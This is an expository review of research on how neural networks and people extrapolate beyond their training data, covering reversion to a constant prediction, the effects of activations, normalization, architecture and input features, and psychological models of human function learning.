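Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite of overconfidence. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move toward a value close to the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input. For squared error, this is the mean of the training labels. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%. The constant can still be a confident prediction. If 95% of the training examples are negative, it gives "negative" a probability of 95%.

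Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions. Some shifts were artificial, such as noise or blur. The natural shifts were drawings and sketches of ImageNet objects, clip art instead of product photographs, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and Amazon reviews by other users. The networks included ResNets and other convolutional designs for images, and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text.

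To measure a shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The shift's score was the average probability the classifier assigned to new inputs being new, which ranges from 0.5, if the two sets are indistinguishable, to 1. They compared this score with the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant. Across the datasets and three loss functions, predictions tended to be closer to the constant when the shift was larger.

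One of those losses has the network predict a mean and a variance. In the networks trained this way on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs, toward the large variance of the best constant prediction. If unfamiliar inputs simply made all outputs shrink, the predicted variance would have shrunk too.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the reviews by new users that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone would move the average prediction toward the constant.

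Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the sizes of the signals inside the network. In trained networks, each layer's weight matrix responds mainly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie largely along them. If a layer responds to only one direction, it passes on 17% of the length of a feature vector at 80 degrees to that direction, and the signal can shrink further in later layers. The bias terms are the same for every input, so they dominate when the rest of the signal is weak.

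Measurements supported each part of this account. When the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 images, a smaller share of the features lay along the directions the weights respond to, and the signal in the later layers shrank. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero and kept only the biases, the output was close to the best constant. The signal also shrank in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and drawings.

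Their theory is narrower, covering only two-class ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with very small steps. As these networks get deeper and wider, each weight matrix comes close to responding to a single direction. If the features of new inputs mostly miss that direction in any layer, the final output is small. The theorem does not prove that the features miss it, but the measurements support this hypothesis for the shifts tested.

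A separate result shows that when the last layer has a bias, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the best constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Predictions did not always move toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to mislead the network, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the constant, even though the altered digits were easy to tell from ordinary ones. The predictions of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces moved toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise. The noise raised the predicted ages, possibly because the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both cases, the size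 of the internal signal tracked whether predictions moved toward or away from the constant, while the measured degree of unfamiliarity did not.

If predictions revert to a constant, engineers can choose a loss that makes that constant safe. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network trained to predict the reward of each choice therefore reverts to predicting −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. In four image datasets, such networks abstained more often as the distribution shift grew and got higher rewards than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. On familiar images, the two got about the same reward.

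### Scaling an input and changing its direction

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that predictions approach the constant as inputs become less likely under the training distribution. Taken literally, this conflicts with Hein and colleagues' theorem, because noise multiplied by a million is extremely unlikely under that distribution, yet a ReLU network assigns nearly 100% confidence to one class for it.

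The findings are compatible because the two groups changed the inputs in different ways. In a network without biases, the gap between two classes' scores is the length of the input multiplied by a number that depends only on its direction. Suppose this number is 5 in the direction of a familiar photograph and 0.1 in the direction of an unfamiliar one. If both inputs have length 1, the confidence is 0.993 for the familiar photograph and 0.52 for the unfamiliar one, consistent with reversion to a constant. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by 50 raises the confidence to 0.993. Scaling changes only the length of an input, whereas natural shifts mostly change its direction. The theory of Kang and colleagues restricts all inputs to length at most 1, which rules out the scaling in the theorem.

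The separation is less clear in practice. A factor of 1.5 was enough for the MNIST network, and real inputs can exceed the training range by that much. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose camera records brighter pixels than any in its training data. Adversarial changes can also raise confidence while keeping pixel values within the permitted range, as both groups of experiments showed.

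Reversion is also usually incomplete. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the table above had an average confidence of 0.800 on house numbers, lower than the 0.949 on its own test images but far above the best constant of 0.1. None of its ten classes contains house numbers, so every prediction was wrong. The CIFAR-10 network of Kristiadi and colleagues, trained with a different procedure, averaged 0.625 on the same dataset. Confidence fell in both networks, as reversion predicts, but they were still badly overconfident.

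Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They note that softmax probabilities can't diverge, that normalization layers limit the signals inside a network, and that very unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs leave little more than the network's biases to determine its output. They therefore restrict their claim about diverging predictions to regression networks without normalization. The third reason fits the evidence best. Kang and colleagues also found reversion in networks trained with squared error, whose outputs have no upper limit. When they trained the same designs with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither, they saw similar trends in the internal measurements.

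### Bounded activations and normalization

A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the output of a network with a hidden layer of sigmoid units can't grow without limit. Rocha and colleagues trained one on x² between −3 and 3, where the target reaches 9 at the edges. Outside that range, its output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The height of each plateau depends on which units remain active at that end, and it need not match the labels at the edge of the data.

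GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, does not set such a limit. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and grows on the other, but a network that fits x² normally contains units facing both ways, so its output can diverge on both sides. Rocha and colleagues found that this happened in 14 of 15 trained networks. In the remaining one, all units faced the same way, so its output returned to a constant on the left.

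Layer normalization limits a network's output by rescaling the values in a layer separately for each input. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the values (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Moving an input ten times farther from the origin multiplies the values by roughly ten, and the division cancels that increase. Batch normalization doesn't limit the output this way at test time, because it divides by fixed numbers saved from training.

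Ziomek and colleagues proved that one layer normalization, anywhere in an infinitely wide fully connected network, bounds the network's prediction at every input, averaged over random initializations. The proof assumes training to convergence with squared error in the NTK regime. The average prediction at an input x is then a sum over the training examples, c₁Θ(x, x₁) + c₂Θ(x, x₂) and so on, where Θ is the kernel and training fixes the coefficients c. The kernel grows with the length of x if the network has no normalization, but one layer normalization caps the kernel's magnitude at some constant C. The average prediction's magnitude therefore never exceeds C times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

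The common bound in this guarantee comes from the solution that gradient descent selects, not from the architecture alone. In a finite network, normalized values have a fixed overall length, so the output is bounded for any given weights as long as no connection bypasses the normalization. But that bound depends on the weights after the normalization, which can be very large. Ziomek and colleagues showed that across all the weights that minimize the training loss, a normalized network's predictions can be arbitrarily large.

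In their small experiments, the outputs of networks with a normalization layer leveled off soon after the edge of the training data, and where the layer sat in the network made little difference. The outputs leveled off even when the target was linear, while an ordinary ReLU network continued the line correctly. Normalization therefore prevents unlimited errors on some targets but introduces new errors on others.

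For a classifier, bounded scores keep the confidence below 1 but don't make it low. If the gap between scores levels off at 7, the confidence stays at 99.9% however much farther the input is from the training data. Guaranteeing uncertainty would require a bound on the gap that is small compared with the gaps on familiar data, and the theorem of Ziomek and colleagues doesn't provide one.

When a model does become less certain on unfamiliar inputs, engineers can use this to detect a shift. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Trust a PFN* for models that take a whole labeled table as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new rows while staying correct on a set of familiar ones. These goals conflict much more when the model is confident about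 the new rows than when it is uncertain. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the loss on the familiar rows therefore ends lower on average when the shift is severe enough. Real shifts may not be that severe, since the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks for which they estimated it. The detector still matched or outperformed 15 alternatives on harmful shifts, so the evidence that it works at moderate distances comes from experiments rather than the proof.

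## Can activation functions, architecture or input features make a network extrapolate correctly?

A ReLU network extrapolates well only if the target continues in straight lines beyond the training data. For other targets, engineers can change the activation function, the architecture or the input features so that the network extrapolates with the right shape. Each of these changes helps on some targets and hurts on others.

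### Activation functions

Xu and colleagues trained networks whose units compute a cosine, a square or a hyperbolic tangent (tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1). The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. Tanh networks, for example, extrapolated tanh targets but not others, and only when the training range was wide. Different tanh functions can be nearly identical over a narrow range. For instance, tanh(x) and 2·tanh(x/2) differ by less than 0.002 between −0.2 and 0.2, but the first levels off at 1 and the second at 2.

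Networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic targets well when they had two layers of weights, but not when they had four. Such a two-layer network computes a quadratic function whatever its weights are. A four-layer network squares three times in succession, so its output can contain powers up to the eighth. The terms above the second power can nearly cancel inside the training range and still dominate outside it. Networks with cosine units were hard to train on high-dimensional inputs, so Xu and colleagues tested them only on cosine targets with one or two inputs.

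Replacing ReLU with GELU changes little, since the GELU networks in the previous section almost always diverged on both sides too. Rocha and colleagues trained one GELU network on x² between −3 and 3. The 34 units whose outputs grow to the right gave the network a final slope of 5.50 on that side, and the 30 whose outputs grow to the left gave it a final slope of −5.93 on the other. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, but the target is 40,000. Between 3 and 6, however, it followed the parabola more closely than a ReLU or a sigmoid network did.

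Of these activations, only the cosine suits a target that repeats. Hay and Sharon (2024), in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, summarize a result that Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020). As the input grows, the output of a ReLU network approaches a line and that of a tanh network approaches a constant. Ziyin and colleagues therefore proposed an activation called Snake, which in its simplest form is x + sin²(x). Its slope is 1 + sin(2x), which is never negative, so the function never decreases. According to Hay and Sharon, this makes training easier because there are fewer local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck. A Snake network can represent a trend, a cycle or both, because Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = 2 sin²(x) and Snake(x) − Snake(−x) = 2x.

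The network has to learn the frequency of the wave, and a small error in the frequency causes a larger error in the prediction with each cycle. If the learned frequency is 1% too high, the prediction is half a cycle off after 50 cycles, with peaks where the target has troughs. Learning a frequency can also fail outright. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, three kinds of sequence model had to predict labels that repeat with a fixed period. Their average error beyond the training range was at most about 0.2% when the position encoding used the exact period, but ranged from 5.5% to 99.6% when the models had to learn the frequencies, depending on the model, the encoding and the period.

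Rocha and colleagues found a similar problem with sine activations on their ripple pattern, sin(x² + y²). The sine networks' training loss was 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. Their error at unseen radii was still 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU. One of the networks that fit the training data best was among the worst at extrapolating.

### Multiplying units together

Another option is to multiply the outputs of units together. Wu and colleagues studied polynomial networks, in which each layer applies ReLU units to the original input and multiplies the results by the outputs of the previous layer. Their theory again leaves out biases, so with N factors the output grows as tᴺ at distance t along a ray. The simplest example is ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)², which has two factors per term and equals x² everywhere.

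The number of factors now determines how the output grows, as the choice of activation did before. With three factors and no biases, the output along any ray from the origin either grows cubically or stays at zero, and neither matches x².

Wu and colleagues also give a condition for learning quadratic functions exactly, modeled on Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues. The training set must contain an input of length 1 along each axis, together with its negative. This isn't enough for some quadratic functions. In two dimensions, the function x₁x₂ is zero at (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives, so a network trained on only these four examples can't distinguish it from a function that is zero everywhere. To learn x₁x₂, the network needs examples in which both coordinates are nonzero.

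### Graph networks and shortest paths

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds. For each of a node's neighbors, a small ordinary network combines the node's numbers, the neighbor's numbers and a description of the edge between them. The graph network usually adds up the results to get the node's new numbers. To make a prediction about the whole graph, it then combines the numbers of all nodes, usually with another sum.

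Earlier researchers had found that graph networks could compute shortest paths in graphs much larger than the training graphs if they took the minimum over neighbors instead of the sum. Xu and colleagues explain this by comparing the network with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which computes distances from a starting node in rounds. In each round, the algorithm adds each neighbor's current distance to the length of the edge connecting it to the node, and keeps the smallest total. If one neighbor is at distance 3 from the start and its edge to the node has length 4, while another is at distance 5 and its edge has length 1, the totals are 7 and 6, so the node's distance becomes 6.

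When the architecture takes the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extend it from 3 + 4 to 300 + 400. If the architecture takes a sum instead, the small network processes one neighbor at a time and never receives both totals. The trained parts must then imitate the minimum with nonlinear functions, which can be accurate on distances in the training range and still fail on larger ones.

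Xu and colleagues generalize this into the hypothesis that a network can extrapolate well if its architecture or inputs already contain the nonlinear steps of the task, leaving only linear steps to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment. They prove one case for a simpler problem, finding the largest degree (number of edges at a node) in a graph. If all nodes start with the same number, summing over neighbors gives a multiple of each node's degree, and the only nonlinear step left is taking the maximum over nodes. Networks that use a maximum for this last step learn the task exactly in the NTK regime if the training graphs are varied enough, while networks that use a sum do not extrapolate well.

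The theorem measures the variety of the training graphs with a list of four numbers per graph: the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. At least four of these lists must be linearly independent, meaning that none of the four is a weighted sum of the others. Every node in a ring of n nodes has degree 2, so the ring's list is (2, 2, 2n, 2n). Any ring's list is a weighted sum of the lists of two other rings of different sizes, so a training set of only rings cannot satisfy the condition, however many it contains.

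In experiments, training on rings, ladders or graphs where every node has degree 4 gave larger errors than training on trees or general graphs, as the theorem suggests. But training on complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge, also worked well. As in rings, all nodes of a complete graph have the same degree, so their lists fail the condition. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary.

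For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues tested the networks on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated better than those that took the sum. Their error was lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. This makes sense for sparse graphs, because a chain of nodes has only one route between any two nodes, so training on chains never requires choosing between routes.

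In the n-body problem, the network predicts the next velocities of objects that attract each other by gravity. Networks given each object's mass, position and velocity did not extrapolate well to unseen masses or distances. Xu and colleagues improved extrapolation by also giving each edge the mass of the attracting object times the vector pointing to it, divided by the cube of the distance. The network could compute this quantity from the original inputs, but it is the gravitational pull up to a constant, so the network only has to add the pulls, multiply by a constant and add the current velocity. In all three tasks, the built-in steps made less difference inside the training distribution, so an in-distribution test would have understated their value.

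### Sine and cosine as inputs

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tests how the choice of inputs affects extrapolation, using the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. The researchers trained an MLP, an ordinary feedforward network, on 128 noiseless values of the sine between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The network had five hidden layers of 256 tanh units and received either x or the pair (sin x, cos x) as input.

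They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN predicts labels for new rows of a table, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The errors below are average absolute errors, given as a percentage of the sine's average absolute value, so a model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 100%.

| Model | Inputs | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
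| MLP | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| MLP | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | series only | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | series with sin x, cos x | not reported | 1.0% |

Sine and cosine inputs turn this test into interpolation, so TabPFN can succeed although it does not extrapolate. The same inputs would be harmful if the polynomial were the true function. The predictions of all the models that used these inputs were 99.8% off when scored against the polynomial.

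TimesFM forecast the sine fairly well without help, apparently because pretraining had biased it toward waves. When it was given values of the polynomial instead, its forecasts still resembled the sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

### When the right features are not enough

A second experiment uses x² and 4^(x−1), which both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. They stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The researchers drew 150 noisy training points between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10. For x², the right features are logarithms, because log(x²) = 2 log x, which is linear in log x.

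Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the window. An MLP given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% of an MLP given x itself. TabPFN also failed, with an error of 85.4%. Always predicting 4 would give an error of 90%. The sine and cosine bring the test inputs back into the training range, but the logarithm only moves them from between 2 and 10 to between 0.69 and 2.30, and the training logarithms end at 0.69. The model still has to extrapolate a line, and neither the MLP nor TabPFN does.

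The researchers conclude that the model class must match the features. But their MLP may have failed partly simply because it used tanh units, which level off. A ReLU network continues in straight lines and might have done better, so the result does not show that all networks fail on these features.

A more flexible model can also extrapolate better. The target sin(x)·cos(2x) equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2. When the inputs were the sines and cosines of x and 2x, linear regression had an error of about 82% outside the training window, because no weighted sum of these inputs produces sin 3x. An MLP could build sin 3x from the same inputs, and its error was 2.5%.

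Partly correct features can do harm. In a task with two repeating inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for the raw inputs. Inside the range, the wrong frequency had the lower error, 0.004 compared with 0.008, so it would have looked like the better choice in a test there. In a task with four interacting inputs, using the exact features for only one, two or three of them gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60, worse than the 0.35 of a network without any such features.

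The results on scientific data follow the same pattern. The researchers predicted the orbital periods of planets from the size of their orbits and the masses of their stars, training on 1,881 planets close to their stars and testing on 481 farther out. Linear regression on logarithms had an error of 3.8% and estimated exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the 1.5 and −0.5 in Kepler's third law. An MLP had an error of 79.0% with the raw inputs and 60.9% with the logarithms.

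A network trained to recognize tumors in tissue images was tested on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random tumor image above a random normal one, was 0.998 for the training hospitals but 0.754 for the new one, whose staining gives the tissue different colors. Correcting the colors with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the new hospital's AUC to 0.984. Rescaling the color channels of each image instead, without any model of dyes, raised it to 0.987. On this task, knowing the cause of the color variation gave no benefit beyond removing it.

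### Data from just outside the training window

When engineers don't know which features are right, they can sometimes collect a few examples from outside the training window. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* calculates how much this helps. Suppose one of two known functions produced the data. There are n training points, the root-mean-square gap between the functions at such points is ε, and the labels have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

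The n labels form a point in n-dimensional space. Under each function, noise scatters this point around a different center, and the two centers are about √n·ε apart. The best test picks the function whose center is nearer to the point. It fails only when noise moves the point more than halfway toward the other center, so it is correct with probability Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The researchers prove that no test on data from the window can exceed this probability for both functions.

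With 100 points, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, the number inside Φ is 10 × 0.01/0.4 = 0.25, so no test is correct more than about 60% of the time in the worse of the two cases. A coin flip would be correct 50% of the time. If the gap just outside the window is 0.2, then with 25 points from there the number is 5 × 0.2/0.4 = 2.5, and the best test is correct about 99% of the time. Reaching that accuracy inside the window would take 10,000 points.

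The bound does not explain the failures in the sine and power-law experiments, where noise was absent or low enough that a test could in principle distinguish the two functions. Even then, standard model selection can fail. In another experiment, the researchers sampled a sine between −π and 0 with little noise and compared four sets of features for linear regression. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to score the candidates, selected the correct features, sine and cosine, in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Scoring the candidates on 100 points between 0 and π selected the correct features every time.

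That second interval supplied a lot of new data because it was as wide as the training window. When the researchers narrowed it to 0.02, accuracy fell to between 57% and 69%. At 0.04, accuracy was 72%, still below the 81% from cross-validation. The extra data also can't distinguish between functions that differ only beyond the interval, such as the two networks in an earlier example that agree up to x = 5.

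### Is exact structure necessary?

Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that the parts and operations of the computation must correspond to those of the process for every admissible input. If the target is x², code that squares a number meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a chain of line segments fitted to x² does not, however small its training error.

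ReLU networks can extrapolate |x| with essentially no error but fail on x², which they cannot represent exactly. This is the main evidence for the view that extrapolation depends on whether the network can represent the target exactly. If too little data or poor optimization caused the failures, the argument goes, they would not follow this pattern so neatly. On this view, the data must also reveal the relevant structure. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven.

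They also apply the idea to parts of a model, since a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. For the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the center, they built rotational symmetry into a group of networks by having them compute r exactly and then fit a function of it. The error was about the same at unseen angles (0.046) as in distribution (0.049), but it rose to 4.88 at unseen distances, where ordinary networks had an error of 2.42.

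The criterion is useful for asking which part of a model has to extrapolate, but the evidence only partly supports it. Rocha and colleagues write that networks succeed again as soon as they can represent the target, yet some of Xu and colleagues' networks failed even on |x|. A network may have to be able to represent the target exactly in order to extrapolate exactly, but training must also select the right function.

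Extrapolation also seems to be useful without being exact. The MLP with sine and cosine inputs only approximates the sine, but its error of 0.3% does not grow with distance because its inputs repeat, so only their period has to be exact. For the tissue images, even less has to be exact. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their criterion. They would count it as refuted if, for instance, a fitted model agreed exactly with a process that is not piecewise linear, under shifts chosen to make the model fail. A model with a small but stable error would not meet that standard, even though it would be useful to engineers.

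### Where the structure comes from

Like the sine and cosine inputs, most of these repairs depend on the designer already knowing something about the answer. Xu and colleagues chose the minimum operation for shortest paths and wrote the law of gravity into the inputs. Rocha and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as the main limit of such methods. Building rotation symmetry into a network does not give it the inverse-square law, so each new domain needs a new specification.

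The objection also applies to their preferred alternative. They searched for a formula for the ripple pattern by combining operations from a fixed list, and the search found sin(x² + y²) essentially exactly. When they removed the sine from the list, the best formula left a squared error of 0.022 on the training data. They answer that every learner depends on prior choices, and that a list of operations can at least be inspected, whereas a network's biases are spread over its architecture, optimizer and initialization. This supports the search's transparency, but the result still depends just as much on the list.

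Structure can also come from other data. Hay and Sharon train a network on many functions from a known family, with a loss that measures the error in the region where they want to extrapolate. The network learns to infer a function's coefficients from samples outside that region. A person still chooses the family, but doesn't need to know which member produced the data. TimesFM required even less human input, since nobody specified that the series in the sine experiment was periodic. Its bias toward periodic functions came from pretraining, and the bias persisted when the data came from the polynomial.

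## How does human extrapolation compare with that of neural networks?

TimesFM continued the sine because its earlier training favored waves. People also bring earlier experience to new data, and psychologists study its effect with function-learning experiments. Participants first learn pairs of magnitudes from the middle of a range, with feedback after each response. They then make predictions outside the training range without feedback.

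### Learning a line, an exponential and a parabola

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects arousal. In each trial, a bar on a screen showed an amount between 0 and 100. The student predicted the level of arousal by setting a second bar to a value between 0 and 250, and a third bar then showed the correct level. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The students were then tested on 45 new amounts, 15 below the training range, 15 inside it and 15 above it.

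Each student learned one of three functions: the line y = 2.2x + 30, an exponential curve that rises more and more slowly toward 200, or the parabola y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which peaks in the middle of the training range. The average error was 2.4 units by the end of training and 3.2 units on new amounts inside the training range.

Outside the training range, most students went well beyond the responses they had learned, in the right direction. On average, their predictions were too low for the line and too high for the exponential and the parabola. The correct answer for the parabola is about 10 at the most extreme test amounts, 1 and 99. A straight line that continues the parabola's slope from the edge of the training range gives 80 at both. The students who extrapolated on both sides averaged 63 at the lower extreme and 81 at the upper, much closer to the straight line than to the parabola.

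The errors on the line are harder to explain, because a student who had learned the rule 2.2x + 30 would be as accurate outside the training range as inside it. The experiment's design may have caused some of the error at the upper end. The correct answer at 99 is about 248 and the response bar stopped at 250, so students could underestimate by much more than they could overestimate. But they also underestimated below the training range, where the correct answers lie between 32 and 94 and the bar left room for errors in both directions.

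The averages do not show how much people differed. Of the 36 students who learned the parabola, 29 extrapolated on both sides, and some followed the true curve closely. Five extrapolated only on the lower side. The other two repeated responses from training, so their predictions outside the range were roughly flat. As DeLosh and colleagues point out, accuracy in training or on new amounts inside the range would not have revealed these differences.

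The number of different amounts students trained on (8, 20 or 50) did not reliably affect their test results. In a second experiment, 24 students learned a similar parabola from pairs of hormone doses and plant heights, without being told that the two were related. They overestimated the parabola by about as much as the first group.

People's existing beliefs about the quantities affect how they extrapolate. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, Byun (1995) found that participants who had learned the training function very well still tended to fall back on prior knowledge in a later extrapolation test.

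### An associative network and a version with a rule

DeLosh and colleagues tested whether simple associations could produce these results. Their associative-learning model (ALM) is a small network with one input node for every half unit of the substance and one output node for every unit of arousal. In each trial it works as follows:

1. Each input node's activation is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the node's amount and the amount shown, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls off.
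2. Each output node multiplies these activations by its connection weights and adds them up.
3. The model picks each response with a probability proportional to the activation of its output node, so its average response is a weighted average of all possible responses.
4. The correct response sets a target activation for each output node, highest for the nodes closest to it. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activation of its input node and to the difference between the target and the actual output.

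The last step is gradient descent on squared error in a model that is linear in its weights. Weights from input nodes far from all the training amounts barely change, just as the weights in the two-weight model barely move along the direction (1, −1).

Suppose ALM learns y = 2x from the amounts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and then receives 90. For simplicity, it has input nodes only at the five training amounts, and γ = 0.03. The node for 70 has an activation of e^(−12), or about 0.000006, and the activation of the node for 60 is about three million times smaller. The third step depends only on the relative size of the activations, so the node for 70 determines the response, which stays near 140. A rule that continues the line gives 180. DeLosh and colleagues tried a wide range of values for γ and the learning rate, but none produced substantial extrapolation.

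Their extrapolation-association model (EXAM) learns in the same way but adds a linear rule when it responds. It matches the new amount to a similar training amount, here 70, and retrieves the learned response of 140. It also estimates a slope from the responses to neighboring training amounts. Because 70 is at the edge of the training range, its only neighbor is 60, so the slope is (140 − 120)/(70 − 60) = 2. The new amount is 20 above 70, so the response is 140 + 2 × 20 = 180.

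If people treated this line as they did the one in the experiment, their average response at 90 would be somewhat below 180 but well above 140. EXAM can reproduce people's underestimation at both edges when learning is incomplete. Its responses start at zero and rise during training, more slowly at the edges because an edge amount has neighbors on only one side. If the learned response to 70 has reached only 137 instead of 140, the slope is 1.7 and the prediction at 90 is 171 instead of 180. At the other edge, if the response to 30 is 57 instead of 60, the slope is 2.3 and the prediction at 10 is 11 instead of 20.

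EXAM matched the students' extrapolations better than ALM or two models that fit polynomial rules. An ordinary polynomial reproduced the line and the parabola exactly, so it made none of the students' errors. The researchers set EXAM's parameters using only responses from training, so they did not fit it to the extrapolations it matched. But they chose its linear rule because an earlier experiment had found that people extrapolate roughly in straight lines. EXAM's explanation of underestimation also depends on its settings, because it continued the line correctly, without underestimating, when all three functions shared one setting.

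### A preference for rising lines

Experiments on iterated learning measure people's expectations by using one person's answers as the next person's training data. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews a 2007 experiment in which Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky placed 288 students in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned 50 pairs of magnitudes from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing. Twenty-eight chains arrived at a rising line, including most of those that began with a falling one. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

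The method rests on a theorem about Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible function, and updates it on data to get a posterior. Suppose learners with the same prior form a chain, in which each draws a function at random from its posterior and uses it to produce data for the next. If one learner's function is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too, because averaging the posterior over the data the prior would produce gives back the prior. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of functions approaches the prior along the chain, from any starting point.

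Suppose there are only two possible functions, a rising line with a prior probability of 80% and a falling line with 20%, and the data indicate the right one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner whose data come from the falling line switches to the rising one with probability 0.37, while the opposite switch has probability 0.09. The two switches balance when 80% of learners hold the rising line, which is its prior probability.

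The result depends on learners drawing from the posterior. If they always chose the most probable function, they would follow the data in this example. Each switch would have a probability of 0.1, and the chains would split evenly between the two lines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people favor rising lines, but the share of chains that ended with one does not measure the prior exactly. The training inputs also came from the whole range, so the experiment reveals an expectation that people may use in extrapolation but does not test extrapolation.

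### Why the kernel decides

Lucas and colleagues express such priors as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats the outputs at different inputs as random quantities, and its kernel K sets how strongly any two of them vary together. Before any data, each output has an average value, usually zero. If that average is zero, the prediction at x after one noiseless training example (x₁, y₁) is y₁ · K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁).

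Suppose the example is an output of 140 at an input of 70. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel, such as e^(−(x − x′)²/200), depends only on the distance between the inputs. It predicts 140 · e^(−2), or about 19, at x = 90, and less than 0.05 at x = 110. The linear kernel x · x′ predicts 140 × (90 × 70)/(70 × 70) = 180 at x = 90 and keeps rising in a straight line. With more examples, the RBF kernel's prediction is a sum of bumps, like an RBF network's, and still returns to the average far from the examples. The linear kernel's prediction is a sum of lines. Very wide ReLU networks also continue in straight lines, for the related reason that their neural tangent kernel grows with distance.

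The linear kernel measures similarity, but it also represents a rule. If y = bx and the slope b has mean 0 and variance 1 before the learner sees any data, the outputs at x and x′ have covariance x · x′, which is the linear kernel. Lucas and colleagues explain that every Bayesian regression of this type has a matching kernel, and every kernel has a matching regression, possibly with infinitely many terms. Learning a rule and generalizing by similarity can therefore be the same calculation. This equivalence describes what a learner calculates but does not determine which mental steps produce the answer.

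Their model combines kernels for rising lines, falling lines, parabolas and other smooth curves, with prior weights in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. This gives rising lines a prior probability of about 88%. The weights come from evidence about which functions people find easier to learn, not from a fit to extrapolation data.

With all four kernels, the Gaussian process model's extrapolations correlated with those of the students DeLosh and colleagues tested at 0.996 for the line and 0.971 for the exponential, but at only 0.513 for the parabola. Two extended versions that allow several relationships in the same data raised the parabola correlation to about 0.96, matching EXAM. The Gaussian processes used the same settings for all three functions, while EXAM had two parameters adjusted for each.

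These correlations are a lenient test because they ignore differences in level and scale. The radial basis function kernel alone also scored 0.996 on the line, even though its predictions eventually return to the average. The correlations therefore can't show which kernel comes closest to people's expectations.

### Learning the kernel from people

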